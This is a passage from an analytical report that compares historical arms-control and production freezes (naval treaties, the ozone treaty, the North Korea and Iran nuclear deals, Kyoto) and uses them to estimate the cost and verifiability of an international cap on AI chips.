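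The reactors were much further behind. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the estimated $4 billion cost, according to GAO's *U.S./North Korean Agreement*. The target for the first reactor was 2003, but KEDO did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Under the agreement, North Korea would not receive the key nuclear parts until it had satisfied inspectors about its past activities. North Korea therefore had to wait years for the most valuable part of the payment, and the United States had reason to doubt that it would ever have to deliver that part.

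In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. KEDO suspended the oil the following month. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the small reactor and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* reports that North Korea claimed to have extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, and on 9 October 2006 the country tested its first nuclear weapon. KEDO had cancelled the power reactors in May 2006. South Korea, which had resisted ending the project, agreed to pay the closing costs (Kerr, in *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*).

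Each government accused the other of breaking the deal first. North Korea's secret enrichment was the more serious breach, since it defeated the purpose of the freeze. But the United States had been slow to lift sanctions and improve relations as promised, and in early 2002 President George W. Bush publicly called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". North Korea's leaders could reasonably have doubted that the promised reactors would arrive. The freeze still achieved something, because the small reactor stood idle for eight years and North Korea never finished the two larger ones.

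### Iran and sanctions relief

In their 2015 agreement with Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift economic sanctions they had imposed because of its nuclear programme. This was Iran's main reward, rather than a cash subsidy or a replacement plant. Lifting the sanctions cost the other parties little money, but they gave up a way of putting pressure on Iran.

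Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The deal let it enrich with 5,060 of the oldest type for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. Iran had to act before it received the main benefits. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, put most of its centrifuges into monitored storage and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed these steps, and sanctions relief began.

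Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars of its own money held abroad, and its oil exports roughly doubled. Long-term investment was slower to return. Other American sanctions remained, and many banks and companies feared that a new president would restore the ones that had been lifted. For example, Iran's national airline ordered 100 Airbus jets and received three.

Those fears were justified. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was within the deal's main limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran, but most large European companies would not risk losing access to the American market. Iran's oil exports fell by well over half.

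Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in July 2019. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade, and by June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had about 440 kilograms at that level. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites that month. In September Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to bring back UN sanctions, which Russia and China refused to recognise. At the start of 2026 no agreement had replaced the deal, and inspectors could not confirm where the 60 percent uranium was.

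### Timing and reversal

A payment is most useful when it replaces what the state would lose. Seversk needed heat, and money alone would not have provided it by the next winter. A replacement also removes the main reason to restart production. Sanctions relief made Iran richer but did not replace what it wanted from its enrichment programme, whether that was fuel, prestige or the option of a bomb.

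The timing of payments determines how much each side can lose if the other quits. Suppose a state gives up production worth $10 billion a year for ten years, in return for $120 billion. If the payer hands over all the money on the first day, the state can quit after a year, having lost $10 billion and gained $120 billion. If the money is due on the last day, the payer can quit just before then, and the state will have lost nearly $100 billion without being paid. If the payer instead pays $12 billion at the end of each year, the state can lose at most $10 billion if the payer quits. Quarterly payments would cut that to $2.5 billion.

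The uranium purchase and North Korea's oil deliveries both worked this way, shipment by shipment. A large power reactor cannot be delivered in useful instalments, because it produces no power until it is finished. Several small coal-fired plants would have suited North Korea better, with the country taking another step of disarmament as each plant opened. At Seversk, Russia could cut plutonium production as soon as the first boiler was ready.

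Payments that the payer can easily take back are worth less to the state receiving them. One US president could restore sanctions on Iran within months, but Iran would have needed years to rebuild the stock it had shipped to Russia. By contrast, the United States could not remove a coal plant from Siberia. But an irreversible payment leaves the payer exposed if the recipient breaks the deal. If North Korea had received its reactors, it could have kept them and restarted its old one. An irreversible payment works best in exchange for an irreversible concession, such as turning warhead uranium into fuel and using it in another country's power plant.

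The successful deals were also easier for other reasons. Russia no longer wanted the plutonium, and the seal hunters hunted for profit, while North Korea and probably Iran valued the ability to build a bomb. Better timing might not have saved the agreement with either country. Changes within a single deal are stronger evidence, since the parties and their aims stayed much the same. Russian uranium deliveries stopped when the United States could not pay in full and resumed once it fixed the problem. Iran broke its limits only after it lost most of the benefits. North Korea is the exception, because it began its secret enrichment while the oil was still arriving.

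## Which conditions best explain why states accepted the cost?

No single condition explains every freeze. Payment brought India, China and the seal-hunting countries into agreements, but the missile treaties did not require it. The two most important conditions seem to be that governments have a way to check on each other that does not endanger them, and that each government believes the limit will not leave it stuck behind a rival or without something its people use every day.

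The table compares nine accepted freezes with three that a government essential to the deal refused. A shared threat is a harm that each side would suffer and could not prevent alone. The producers column counts only producers essential to the deal.

| Case | Main value | Substitute | Side payment | Shared threat | Parity | Producers | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Rivalry | Carriers, cruisers | Pacific bases left unfortified | Weak | US and Britain only | 3–5 | Easy to count, hard to weigh |
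| Missile launchers, 1972 | Rivalry | More warheads | No | Nuclear war | Rough | 2 | Satellites |
| Warheads, 1991 | Rivalry | No | Some dismantling aid | Nuclear war | Yes | 2 | Inspectors |
| CFCs, 1987–92 | Civil | Some, then many | For poorer countries | Ozone loss | Not relevant | A few large companies | Trade reports, air samples |
| Fur seals, 1911 | Civil | Hunting on land | Share of skins | Shrinking herd | Not relevant | 4 | Ships and ports |
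| Russian uranium, 1993 | Little left | Not needed | About $17 billion | Theft of bomb material | Rough | 1 | Meters on pipes |
| Russian reactors, 2003 | Civil | Coal plants | Cost of the plants | Theft of bomb material | Rough | 1 | Easy |
| North Korea, 1994 | Rivalry | Reactors, never finished | Fuel oil | Weak | No | 1 | Reactor easy, enrichment hard |
| Iran, 2015 | Both | Little | Sanctions relief | Weak | No | 1 | Inspectors |
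| *Refused:* missile freeze, 1964 (Soviet Union) | Rivalry | No | No | Nuclear war | No | 2 | Early satellites |
| *Refused:* Kyoto Protocol (United States) | Civil | Expensive | To others only | Climate change | Not relevant | Very many | Fuel records |
| *Refused:* fissile material treaty (Pakistan) | Rivalry | No | No | Weak | Not in Pakistan's view | A few | Hard for old stocks |

All nine freezes that states accepted had few essential producers, but so did two of the three they refused. Having few producers helps because each extra government can refuse or cheat. Lamberth and Scharre note that Cold War arms control often needed only two countries to agree. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone could rebuild those treaties now that there are three nuclear "peers". The number of producers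 matters more than the number of signatories. Almost 200 states belong to the Montreal Protocol, for example, but most never made CFCs.

The best evidence comes from governments that refused a limit and later accepted a similar one, since much about their situation stayed the same. The Soviet Union rejected a missile freeze in 1964 and accepted one in 1972, after it had caught up. Nuclear war was just as frightening in 1964, so a shared threat was not enough. India and China refused the ozone treaty of 1987 and joined after richer countries created a fund. Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruiser limits in 1927 and succeeded in 1930. By then they had new leaders, an economic crisis and a better formula, so it is hard to say which mattered.

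### Why the United States refused Kyoto

In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, richer countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level for the years 2008 to 2012. The United States signed, with a target of 7 percent, but never ratified. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States pushed hardest for the Montreal Protocol on ozone because Americans expected to gain enormously from it, and rejected Kyoto because they expected to lose.

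| United States, billions of dollars | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if only the United States complies | 1,373 | About 0 |

On these figures, Americans would get about $170 in benefits for each dollar spent on the ozone treaty and less than 4 cents for each dollar spent on Kyoto.

The ozone figures are the EPA's, and the Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, mainly because it set no limits for developing countries. They also expected the United States to suffer less from warming than most countries. Their cost estimate depends heavily on trading, which lets a company pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere instead of making its own. The American cost would fall to $91 billion with worldwide trading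 and rise to $852 billion with none.

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the EPA used a low discount rate, which gives more weight to benefits for future generations. Sunstein accepts that a lower rate would greatly increase the benefits of climate policy, but Kyoto's benefit to the United States would have to be 27 times as large to cover its cost to the country. For the world, the same economists put the benefit at $96 billion and the cost at $217 billion or more.

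Sunstein cites these numbers to show what influential people believed, without endorsing them. But Nordhaus and Boyer published them in 2000, three years after the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. In the late 1990s, senators had heard a much wider range of forecasts. The Clinton administration forecast that a family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study forecast a cost of $2,700 per household. Sunstein's explanation therefore depends on senators having a rough sense that Kyoto was a bad deal, which seems likely enough.

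Several governments that did accept Kyoto got very easy terms. Russia's target was its 1990 level of emissions, and the collapse of its economy had already put it 30 percent below that. It could sell the difference, which amounted to a large side payment, and its ratification brought the treaty into force in 2005. Germany promised an 8 percent cut when its emissions were already down 10 percent. Canada eventually withdrew, but the other countries with targets met them, some by buying permits, although Sunstein had expected many to miss theirs.

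The lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) replies that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone loss. A few companies made most CFCs, whereas nearly every business and household uses fossil fuels. His point is hard to separate from Sunstein's, because the cost was high in large part because so many users had no cheap alternative. Two American budget officials, Orszag and Dinan (2008), add that a cheaper method of cutting emissions would do little to change which countries benefit, so a government that expects little damage from warming would still have little reason to pay.

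### Pakistan and the fissile material treaty

Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty banning its production for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed in 1995 to work on one, but left open whether it would cover material that states already had. The conference decides by consensus, so any of its 65 members can block a decision. In May 2009 it adopted a plan to start negotiating, but Pakistan soon withdrew its support and has objected ever since.

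Pakistan complains that a halt to new production would lock it into a smaller stock than India's. It also objects to a 2008 decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, to let members sell reactor fuel to India. Imported fuel for power plants leaves India free to use its own uranium for weapons. Pakistan wants a treaty that also reduces existing stocks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that India had enough material for 300 weapons and Pakistan enough for 150, and that each made enough for another 10 a year. A treaty signed today would permanently fix Pakistan's stock at half of India's. If both kept producing for 15 years, they would have enough for 450 and 300. The gap would still be 150 weapons, but Pakistan's stock would be two-thirds of India's.

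Pakistan's objection is understandable but weaker than it looks. India and Pakistan have similar numbers of finished warheads, a little under 200 each, so the dispute is mostly about material that might become warheads later. If each can already destroy the other's cities, a larger stock adds little to deterrence. Pakistan replies that it also needs smaller weapons to stop India's larger army. Refusing also lets Pakistan continue production in the meantime.

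Meeting Pakistan's demand would make the treaty much harder to check. Inspectors can tell whether a known plant is running, but they cannot easily establish how much plutonium a country made decades ago or whether it has declared everything.

The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all said that they no longer make fissile material for weapons. They have more than they need, so they would give up almost nothing under a treaty that banned production.

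### Would states have done it anyway?

Those four countries illustrate what Downs and colleagues expect almost everywhere. In their 1996 article, they replied to scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. These scholars concluded that enforcement matters little, and that most breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of money and skill.

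Downs and colleagues compare judging treaties by compliance to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, if governments sign only treaties that require small changes, a good record of compliance doesn't show that they would keep a treaty that required large ones.

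Most of their evidence concerns arms. They estimate that SALT II let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. START I and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required real cuts, but the Soviet Union was changing so fast that its earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. In trade, stricter rules came with stronger enforcement. Under GATT, the earlier trade agreement, members authorised retaliation only once, but they made it close to automatic when they founded the World Trade Organization. Lamberth and Scharre's survey similarly finds that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

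The naval treaty is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. They call it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and emphasise how much the signatories cheated, as their theory predicts for a demanding treaty without enforcement. But most of the cheating concerned the weight of ships. The powers scrapped the ships they had promised to scrap, and Britain gave up new ships for which it had already drafted a budget.

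Downs and colleagues argue that most of the early CFC cuts came before countries ratified the ozone treaty, so the treaty may only have recorded what they already meant to do. Sunstein partly agrees, since the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. But he thinks an agreement still mattered, partly because European governments wanted only a freeze, and partly because companies and governments may have made some of the early cuts in expectation of the treaty.

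Timing is therefore weak evidence that a treaty did nothing. A stronger argument against the objection is that governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production altogether, a cut too deep to call symbolic. The agreement does fit the broader theory that deep cuts need penalties or rewards behind them, because by then governments had a ban on trade with countries outside the treaty and a fund for poorer countries.

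The objection is most convincing for the launcher freeze of 1972, which required little sacrifice from the United States and perhaps not much from the Soviet Union. That agreement does not prove that states will accept a large loss.

### The danger of being watched

The need to check compliance can also keep states from signing a deal. Coe and Vaynman think that in many rivalries, any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also put the inspected state at risk. They find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

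A state might face the following choices about a treaty that would otherwise be worth 10 to it:

| Type of checking | Expected loss from cheating | Loss from revealing secrets | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| Satellites | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Inspectors anywhere | 1 | 14 | −5 |

Only the version of the treaty verified by satellite is worth signing. If the weapon were easy to hide from satellites, the expected loss from cheating would rise from 6 to 15, and the state would be better off with no treaty, even if inspections were increased.

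Iraq's experience shows that the fear of exposure is reasonable. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, so Iraq was partly right when it complained for years that the inspectors were spies.

Battleships and missile silos mostly avoided this problem because outsiders could count them without going inside. Warheads were harder to count without revealing their design, so START I let inspectors look at the front of a missile and count the warheads, but allowed the owner to cover them. Careful rules like this can sometimes make inspection possible without exposing secrets, even where that seemed impossible.

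The theory explains less in cases like Kyoto, where checking compliance was fairly easy and cost was the obstacle. It also assumes that both sides want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that governments have to be open to a deal before the technical questions matter, and that they do not seem open to one today.

### Do limits require parity?

Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, made a stronger claim in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (Council on Foreign Relations, 24 September 2026). He wrote that rivals had reached every bilateral agreement on strategic arms either when they were already at overall parity or when one of them had decided that it could not win and preferred to lock in its disadvantage. He added that no agreement between unequal states had ever made the leader give up its overall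 advantage, or held back the weaker state before it had accepted defeat.

This seems to be the first statement of the rule in that form. Before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire had argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would not accept limits while it thought it could catch up, but he did not yet present this as a historical rule. In November, Mahmood (2026) repeated the September version almost word for word in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in a Pakistani newspaper.

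The general idea is much older, and was the Soviet Union's reason for rejecting a freeze in 1964. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also places the start of nuclear arms control after the American lead had gone. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) goes further, citing the strategist Colin Gray, who thought meaningful limits between adversaries were politically impossible. Gray's view is difficult to reconcile with the scrapping of 70 battleships or with START I.

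McGuire's rule fits most of the Cold War treaties. SALT II, START I and New START set equal limits, and in SALT I the Soviet lead in launchers roughly offset the American lead in warheads. Other cases fit less well:

- **The partial test ban, 1963.** McGuire notes that it bound both sides equally and that both had already done a great deal of testing. But the United States had several times as many warheads, and the Soviet Union had not given up the race. The treaty left underground testing free, so the best defence of the rule is that this limit was too weak to matter.
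- **The intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987.** The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. McGuire says that Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded his country could not afford to keep competing. A new book by Jane Vaynman, which New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises, suggests another explanation. She argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make agreements possible because it leaves rivals uncertain about each other.
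- **North Korea, 1994.** The two sides were wildly unequal, and the weaker one stopped its reactor without any sign that it had given up on the bomb. It also cheated, and the deal collapsed, so this is a counterexample to the wording of the rule but not an encouraging one.

The naval treaty of 1922 is the hardest case to explain, because the United States settled for equality with Britain even though it could have outbuilt any other country in a long race.

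Five countries signed that treaty, so it falls outside McGuire's claim about two-country agreements, but it still bears on the broader idea that states in the lead do not give up an advantage. The American case may not contradict that idea, because the ships that would have given the United States its lead were still being built. The British and American fleets of 1922 were not far apart, so a limit based on existing ships was close to parity. Congress also might never have paid for the larger fleet. Japan fits the idea better, since its chief delegate knew that his country would probably lose an arms race, although he also got a freeze on American bases in return.

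Whether 1922 breaks the rule therefore depends on what "advantage" means. The United States gave up a huge advantage if the word means industrial capacity, but may not have had much of one if it means what voters were willing to pay for. The rule is also weakened by the term "overall parity", which is vague enough to fit almost any treaty after the event. Governments at parity may not want to stay there, either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states often negotiate for disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, and finds all three motives in President Nixon's handling of the ABM Treaty.

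The evidence better supports a narrower claim. A state that is behind in a military race and expects to catch up will rarely accept a limit that keeps it behind, unless it gets something valuable in return. The Soviet Union in 1964, Pakistan since 2009, and Japan, which demanded equal naval limits in the 1930s, all fit this pattern. The historical record offers much less evidence about the leading state, which may accept a limit because the race is expensive or unpopular at home.

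### Which conditions look necessary?

Some way to detect a large violation seems nearly necessary. Every freeze that lasted had one, even if it was only counting ships in a harbour. Detection did not have to be perfect, since the ozone treaty survived several years of illegal CFC-11 production.

When states value something because it helps them compete with a rival, the weaker side also needs a reason to stop trying to catch up, such as parity, compensation or a belief that it has already lost the race. When something has civilian uses, its users need either a substitute or a payment that covers most of what they lose. CFC users in poorer countries had both, and the Siberian cities got coal plants as a substitute, but American drivers and power companies would have got neither under Kyoto.

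A shared threat helps, but it was not enough to produce a missile freeze in 1964 or American ratification of Kyoto. It is also not required, since the naval powers agreed mainly to save money. Having few producers makes any deal easier to reach and check. It may even be necessary, but the evidence is weak because Kyoto is the only refused deal here that involved many producers, and it had other problems.

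Twelve cases are too few to prove much of this. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, so most combinations have no example. Even if the nine accepted freezes were a random sample of all the freezes that states might accept, and all nine shared a condition, up to 28 percent of acceptable freezes could still lack it, at a 95 percent confidence level.

The cases are not a random sample. Governments rarely open talks they expect to fail, so the freezes with the worst prospects were mostly never negotiated. Several entries in the comparison are also matters of judgement. For example, someone who thought Congress would have built the whole American fleet could reasonably score parity in 1922 differently.

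## What would a cap on AI chips cost, and could anything replace the chips?

A cap on AI chips would probably cost more than any freeze states have accepted so far, because most of the chips serve ordinary customers and the stock is growing very fast. Governments could keep much of the chips' value by controlling how companies use them instead of how many they own, but most of the tools for doing this safely are unfinished.

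### What a cap would touch

In mid-2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing capacity of roughly 44 million H100s. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and analysts now use it as a unit of computing capacity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres, some unfinished, had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 44 million.

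This figure is rough because the estimates for most chips in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The database converts other chips into H100s by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform, so a million of Google's newest chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

Total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Sales of new capacity have grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow towards it. On that more cautious assumption, a freeze at 44 million would compare with no treaty as follows.

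| Years after the freeze | Stock without a treaty | Frozen stock as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 million | 40% |
| 2 | 275 million | 16% |
| 3 | 688 million | 6% |

The trend may well slow before then. But even if the stock only doubled each year, a three-year freeze would leave the world with an eighth of the chips it would otherwise have had.

The United States would bear most of this loss. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10 percent in China. The five largest buyers were on track to spend $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Super Data Science Podcast's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks*, a weak source for such a large number. In China, Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba would spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments, according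 to a forecast quoted in the newsletter *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*.

The $725 billion is more than 2 percent of American output. The two new battleships a year that naval experts assumed in 1922 would have cost about 0.1 percent.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates that AI investment also accounted for about 1 percentage point of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 percent of the total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* notes that this exceeds the contribution of computer investment at the height of the dot-com boom. The estimate measures what companies spent on AI, not what users gain from the chips. If a cap stopped the spending, the builders and engineers would eventually find other work, so the figure is a better guide to the costs of adjusting to a cap than to the benefits lost.

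### Is some of the spending wasted?

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, which gave some support to people who think companies are overspending. Zitron (2026) calls the AI boom a bubble in *Where're All The AI Chips?* and asks where all the chips are. If many are sitting unused, a freeze would cost less than the spending suggests, because some of the chips it prevented would have been wasted.

Customers still seem to want more chips and AI services than they can get. Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026) reports that demand for advanced chips exceeded supply in the third quarter. Earlier in the year, Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their usage limits faster at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while demand for its coding assistant surged (Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*). A strict cap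 would probably lead to more such rationing. Some chips could sit idle even during a shortage if they are waiting for buildings and electricity.

The fall in share prices strengthens the case for a cap only a little. In 1922 governments were paying for the battleships, so a treaty let them cut spending. Private companies buy most AI chips, so a cap would save their shareholders money but reduce the government's tax revenue. Investors can also cut back without a treaty. If they do, a freeze would take away less but also save less, as with the battleships that Congress might never have funded. And a government whose stock market is falling may not want to announce a cap that would push it down further.

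### How much of the value is civil?

One way to separate civil value from rivalry value is to look at what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Capacity, in H100s |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
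| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

Together these developers used about 6.1 million. If world capacity doubles every seven months, it was about 22 million at the time, so they used 28 percent of it. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training new models. If the others did the same, about 14 percent of the world's AI chips were used to develop new frontier models. The rest ran existing models for users or did other work for cloud customers and technology companies.

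Most of the rivalry value comes from that 14 percent, but rivalry and civilian uses overlap. A model that a company trains to beat its competitors may also be useful to doctors and programmers. And a chip used to answer customers' questions today can be used to train a new model tomorrow, whereas nobody could turn a cargo ship into a battleship overnight. A rival therefore has some reason to worry about every chip, even though most are used for civilian work.

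| | Battleships | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main value | Rivalry | Civil | Mostly civil, but easy to redirect |
| Main buyers | Governments | Makers of refrigerators, foam and electronics | Private companies |
| Share of the final product's cost | Not relevant | Small | Large |

CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so users hardly noticed when manufacturers replaced them. Computing is much of the price of an AI service. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, whereas the world's CFC producers sold about $1 billion of CFCs a year. A shortage of chips would therefore raise prices or reduce service far more than a shortage of CFCs did.

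### Limiting training and leaving the rest alone

One substitute for a cap on chips is a limit on the largest training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would set such a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models.

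The draft's limits are strict enough that nobody could use the same methods to train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also forbid groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites.

Simple arithmetic shows why the number is so low. Running at half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

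| Capacity, in H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 1 million | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 44 million | Under a second | 23 seconds |

(No one could coordinate millions of chips this efficiently on such a small job, so the last two rows are only a measure of scale.)

The table also shows that if 10²⁴ FLOP is a dangerous amount of training, existing chips could do it many times a day. Freezing the number of chips at today's level would slow the growth of training runs, but it would not prevent any run that is possible now. To prevent dangerous runs by limiting the number of chips alone, governments would have to scrap nearly all of them, and people would lose services they use every day.

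MIRI's approach would preserve those services but give up better ones. Scher and colleagues admit that it would forgo useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. But Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, write that even AI frozen at today's level would, over the next 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did.

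### Keeping the chips under watch

A limit on training needs some way to tell what chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could do this. They would first count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. The owner would log every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trusted. Finally, they would check whether the chips had enough unexplained hours to carry out a forbidden training run.

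This last step is very demanding. A fairly small data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 99 percent of them, the remaining 876,000 are enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is three times MIRI's limit.

Slowing the connections between chips could make the job easier. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, they might need to send 100 gigabytes per update, while an answer to a user's question takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer questions, but they would be very inefficient at training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. The restriction would work less well if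 engineers learned to train with much less communication, or if developers improved models mainly through work that resembles ordinary use.

Monitored chips would replace unmonitored ones roughly as HCFCs replaced CFCs, providing much the same service with less danger. But their safety would depend on the monitoring, whereas HCFCs do less damage than CFCs wherever they are used. A government could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, as North Korea did with its fuel rods in 2002. A chip that physically could not train models would be a closer match to an HCFC, but Scher and Thiergart say such chips still need development.

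In 2024 they expected most of their methods to take years of research. Inspectors and cameras could be used right away, while a tamper-proof device that sits beside a chip and checks its work might take less than two years to design and test. The methods available now are therefore intrusive, since they put foreigners inside data centres, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks.

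### Getting more from each chip

Users would also lose less if each chip did more work. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much. Much of this gain came from newer chips, because they can be better at running models than their peak speed suggests.

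A cap measured in H100s would not count that improvement. A country could replace old chips with new ones of the same rated capacity and run far more AI than before, much as the SALT I freeze on launchers let both sides put more warheads on each missile. A company using AI to answer customers' questions would welcome this, but if governments wanted the cap because they feared large numbers of capable AI agents, the new chips would allow more of those too.

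Better software has a similar effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the price of running a model of a given quality falls by about 98 percent a year. Under a freeze, the same chips could therefore serve many more people with models as good as today's. Training methods also improve, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a stronger model each year, which is why MIRI's draft would restrict some AI research as well as chips. Restricting research makes the treaty harder to accept and much harder to check, because inspectors can't count ideas as they can chips.

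### Can anyone count AI?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, make the most direct attack on the idea of a cap. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. The same model, they argue, can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign, with "no inspectable change in inventory". States compete over chip-hours, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these can be inspected or capped. They also expect that China would sign a treaty and cheat while the United States obeyed it.

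Nobody can tell a harmless chip from a dangerous one by looking at it. But a chip can run for at most 8,760 hours a year, so inspectors who know how many chips a country has also know the most computing it can do in that time. They cannot easily find out what the computing was for.

Manufacturing of these chips is also unusually concentrated, which makes counting them more realistic. Voltgrid News reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, earned 75 percent of the revenue of firms that only make chips designed by others. That figure includes chips for phones and other products, so it is not TSMC's share of AI chips. Chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Astral Codex Ten argues that regulating AI chips would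 be easier than regulating sedatives, which also requires registered factories and inspections, because fewer factories make the chips. The post's rough guess is that registration and inspection would add a few percent to chip prices, not counting the effect of the scarcity that a cap would create.

Dodge and Hochberg accept that the inputs are concentrated, and they want the United States to use this to deny chips to China. But export controls also depend on tracking chips, and they describe how poorly this works. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 100,000 H100s, a tiny part of the world's stock but thousands of times more than MIRI would allow outside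 a monitored site.

The leaks are a serious problem for a treaty, though a deal would give both governments a reason to stop them. The West's control of key inputs may not last either, and Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that it will fall by half in five to ten years. Their objection is stronger against a treaty that tries to judge every use of AI than against one that only counts chips, but a treaty that only counts chips would also lose the most value from civilian uses.

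### The case for letting the stock grow

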